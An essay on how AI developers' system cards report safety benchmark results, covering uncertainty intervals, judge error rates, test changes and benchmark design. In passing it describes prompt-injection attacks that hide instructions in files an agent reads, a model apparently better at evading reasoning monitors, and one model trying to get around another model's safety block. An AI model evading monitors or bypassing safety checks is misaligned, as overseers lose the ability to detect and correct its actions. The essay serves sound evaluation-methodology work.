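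Mythos 5 took second place on the 112 malicious computer-use tasks by an even smaller margin. It refused 85.71% and Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%, a difference of about one task. Bold type makes a long table easier to scan, and when scores are this close, a developer could bold every model that is not clearly worse than the leader.

Noise is visible in some of the attack results. Anthropic tested its models against Shade, the security company Gray Swan's automated attacker, which hides instructions in material that a coding agent reads. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded at least once against Mythos 5 in 8 scenarios without extra safeguards and in 11 with them. On computer-use tasks, the count for Sonnet 4.6 with thinking rose from 6 of 14 scenarios without safeguards to 9 with them, while the share of successful attempts fell from 12.0% to 6.2%. Safeguards are unlikely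 to help an attacker, so differences of about three scenarios are probably weak evidence of which model is safer.

A result that is not statistically significant can also be consistent with a large change. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the appropriate response rate was 74% (± 9%) for Sonnet 4.6 and 63% (± 10%) for Sonnet 5. Anthropic calls this a regression that is not statistically significant. That is correct if the two results are independent, because the 95% interval for the change then runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 2. Publishing this interval would show readers that the test was too small to rule out a serious decline.

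### When the test changes

Anthropic notes under many of its tables that results for older models differ from previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". These differences can be large. The Sonnet 5 card lists a harmless rate of 98.51% (± 0.14%) for Fable 5 on claude.ai, while the Fable 5.1 card lists 99.54% (± 0.07%) for the same model. The measured harm rate fell by more than two thirds, and the change is seven times the original ±.

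The revision also reversed a ranking. In its own card, Sonnet 5 had the highest rate on claude.ai, at 99.20%, but the revised figure puts Fable 5 ahead.

A revised claude.ai system prompt for Fable 5 may explain why only its rate there changed. Fable 5's rate without a system prompt stayed at 96.94%, and Sonnet 5's rate on claude.ai stayed at 99.20%. New test prompts or a new judge would probably have changed those rates too. A revised system prompt would also explain why Fable 5's refusals of benign requests on claude.ai rose slightly, from 0.49% to 0.59%. If this is the cause, Anthropic ran the same evaluation on a changed product with the same name.

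The Fable 5.1 card is much clearer about changes to a set of cyberattack tasks. Anthropic reports that it removed two tasks, added seven, improved the isolation of the test environment and replaced the grader that detects cheating with a newer model. It then reran four models under the new conditions and standardised on eight runs for each. Readers can therefore compare those four models, but they can't tell how much each change moved the scores.

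OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with newer scores. It also keeps a dated change log. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original run. No uncertainty interval would have covered that error, so a public log of corrections is a useful addition to an uncertainty budget.

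### Comparisons that the test design favours

OpenAI builds its main safety benchmarks from conversations in which its existing models did not give ideal responses. This focuses the benchmarks on difficult cases, and OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It can also bias the comparison towards a new model. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 50 of 1,000 prompts, and 10 of those prompts are the same. On a test made of the 50 prompts the old model failed, the old model would have a safe rate of 0% and the new model 80%.

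OpenAI acknowledges this effect for its known jailbreaks, which attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. This guards against a different problem, in which a model learns to resist only one attacker's style. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Sonnet 4.6, because contestants developed some of the new benchmark's attacks against that model. The fairest comparison uses prompts that the developer chose without reference to any of the models being tested.

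That benchmark, which Gray Swan built with several partners, is also an example of one name covering two measurands. It tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that an AI agent reads. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and tested its models without additional safeguards. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, some from a later round, and tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Both report the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. OpenAI's figure is 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These two figures are comparable with each other, but not with the rates in Anthropic's card.

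The number of attacks also makes the sample look larger than it is. The attacks in Anthropic's version belong to 28 scenarios. If OpenAI's average also covers about 28, and an attacker always succeeds in some scenarios and never in others, the standard error of the 8.5% would be 5.3 points. Success rates probably differ less than that between real scenarios, and the gap between the two models is large, but reports should still give the number of scenarios along with the number of attacks.

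Reports also differ in whether they score whole conversations or individual messages. Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if every response in it was. OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that comply with its policy in simulated mental health conversations. If each message had an independent 2% chance of breaking the policy, about 18% of 10-message conversations would contain at least one violation. The same behaviour would then give a safe rate of 98% by message and about 82% by conversation.

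### When the judge may see less of one model

The judge's unreported error rates matter most in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 tasks and judged each model's written reasoning for signs of misaligned behaviour. Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. The judge could therefore have lower sensitivity for Astra.

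Suppose, hypothetically, that false alarms are negligible and the judge catches 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour. If it also catches 80% of Astra's, Astra's true rate is 53% lower than Sol's. If it catches 60% of Astra's, the reduction is 37%, and if it catches 40%, the reduction is 6%. This is Fiedler's problem of a judge with different error rates on two models, and the developer's own findings give a reason to expect it here.

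Two points support OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is better aligned. First, OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and it may not do the same in ordinary coding. Second, Astra did better in tests that look at a model's actions. In one, after a second model blocked a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra never did. The direction of the change is therefore credible, but its size is uncertain. People could estimate how much the judge misses for each model by reading a random sample of that model's unflagged tasks, including the actions as well as the reasoning.

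The definition of harm can affect a reported rate as much as the judge does. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as "deliberately conservative", so that it sees more kinds of failure. The flagged responses include some in which Fable 5.1 refused to give an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely, and Anthropic notes that many actively discouraged drug use. A strict rule is sensible for finding problems, but it makes the 5.33% harm rate a poor estimate of how often the model gives seriously harmful help. A second rate that excluded responses like these would show how much the rule affects the result.

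### Benchmarks and research papers

MLCommons reports AILuminate results as grades. In the first full version of the benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), a system earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its responses violate the benchmark's rules. The lower grades depend on how its violations compare with those of reference models. Coarse grades avoid the false precision of a percentage with two decimal places, but they still need an uncertainty budget. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 0.1% of a perfectly safe system's responses, so without a correction that system would miss the top grade about half the time. False alarms would also distort the lower grades.

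Research papers on benchmarks rarely report uncertainty. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests. The review covers many kinds of benchmarks, so it doesn't give a rate for safety tests. A paper could also count toward the 16% even if its statistical test ignored judge error and treated related prompts as independent.

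Papers on attacks and defences sometimes report an audit of the judge, which the system cards leave out. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* both checked their judges against people, though neither used the results to correct its rates. The cards sometimes give a sampling interval instead. The study of scientific reviewers by Kim and colleagues reports both in one table.

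### Why developers leave so much out

Human labels cost money, and a card with dozens of tests would need many of them, but a developer doesn't have to audit every test at once. For example, suppose an automated judge supplied the labels for the general test of harmful requests, on which Sonnet 5's harm rate was 3.35%. If people labelled 500 randomly chosen flagged responses, they could estimate the share of false alarms to within about 4.5 percentage points. If they labelled another 500 that the judge had passed and found no harm, at most about 0.6% of the passed responses would be harmful. Labelling all 1,000 responses would take one person about 33 hours at two minutes each.

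Developers already do much of this reading. Anthropic's policy experts examined transcripts in each area of the Sonnet 5 safety tests, and its alignment team reviewed hundreds more by hand. They were looking for patterns, so they had reason to choose interesting transcripts over random ones. If they also labelled a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, they could estimate its error rates from the same review sessions.

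Readability is a better argument for keeping the main tables short. Most readers of a system card want to know whether the new model is safer than the old one, and a full budget for every row would make the answer hard to find. In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives no figures for single-turn requests and describes the harmless rates as "high". But the full budget can go in an appendix, and even a short note beside a score can be informative. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a newer model, marks individual benchmark scores with the effort setting and whether safeguards were on, so readers know which version of each model the score describes. The page's benchmark table gives no intervals, although they would take no more space than these notes.

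Developers also have good reason to keep test prompts secret. If the prompts became public, they could end up in training data, and a model could score well because it had seen the test. Attackers could study them too. But developers can still publish the number of prompts, how many groups they form, and how often the judge disagreed with people. Anthropic already gives the number of prompts for some tests but not others.

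Secrecy makes these counts more important, because outsiders can't rerun the test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, assesses the quality of the documentation and does not test the models. It compares the card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability. A reviewer working only from the documentation can recalculate an interval only if the developer has published the counts behind it.

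A developer could also fairly argue that absolute rates hardly matter when the gap between models is large, because the cards exist to compare models. OpenAI describes its scores for earlier models as a guide to relative performance. A plausible uncertainty budget would probably not overturn the 15.8-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 on malicious coding requests. However, a small change in the judge's specificity could account for all of a one- or two-point gap. A developer with limited time should therefore start by preparing budgets for the closest comparisons and the lowest harm rates.

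### The lines to add

Five additions would let a reader reconstruct most of a budget:

1. **The counts.** Give the number of prompts, the number of templates or scenarios they come from, the responses per prompt and the number of harmful responses.
2. **The judge.** Name the model and its settings, and publish how many harmful and harmless calibration items it labelled correctly and incorrectly, with the source of those items.
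3. **The interval.** State its confidence level, whether it applies to these prompts or to new ones like them, and which sources of uncertainty it includes. Replace a bare 100% with an upper bound.
4. **The rate.** Give the raw and corrected rates, or call the result a flag rate if nobody has checked the judge.
5. **The changes.** List what differs from the previous card, and report at least one older model's result under both the old and the new test.

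For the invented budget, the first four would fit in a note under the table:

> The corrected harm rate is 1.1%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3.3%, for new prompts from similar templates. The test used 50 templates with 20 prompts each and one response per prompt. The judge flagged 30 of the 1,000 responses (3.0%). On separate human-labelled items, it flagged 90 of 100 harmful responses and passed 392 of 400 harmless ones. The bound includes uncertainty from prompt sampling, judge error and the definition of harm. It assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on this model's responses as on the labelled items.
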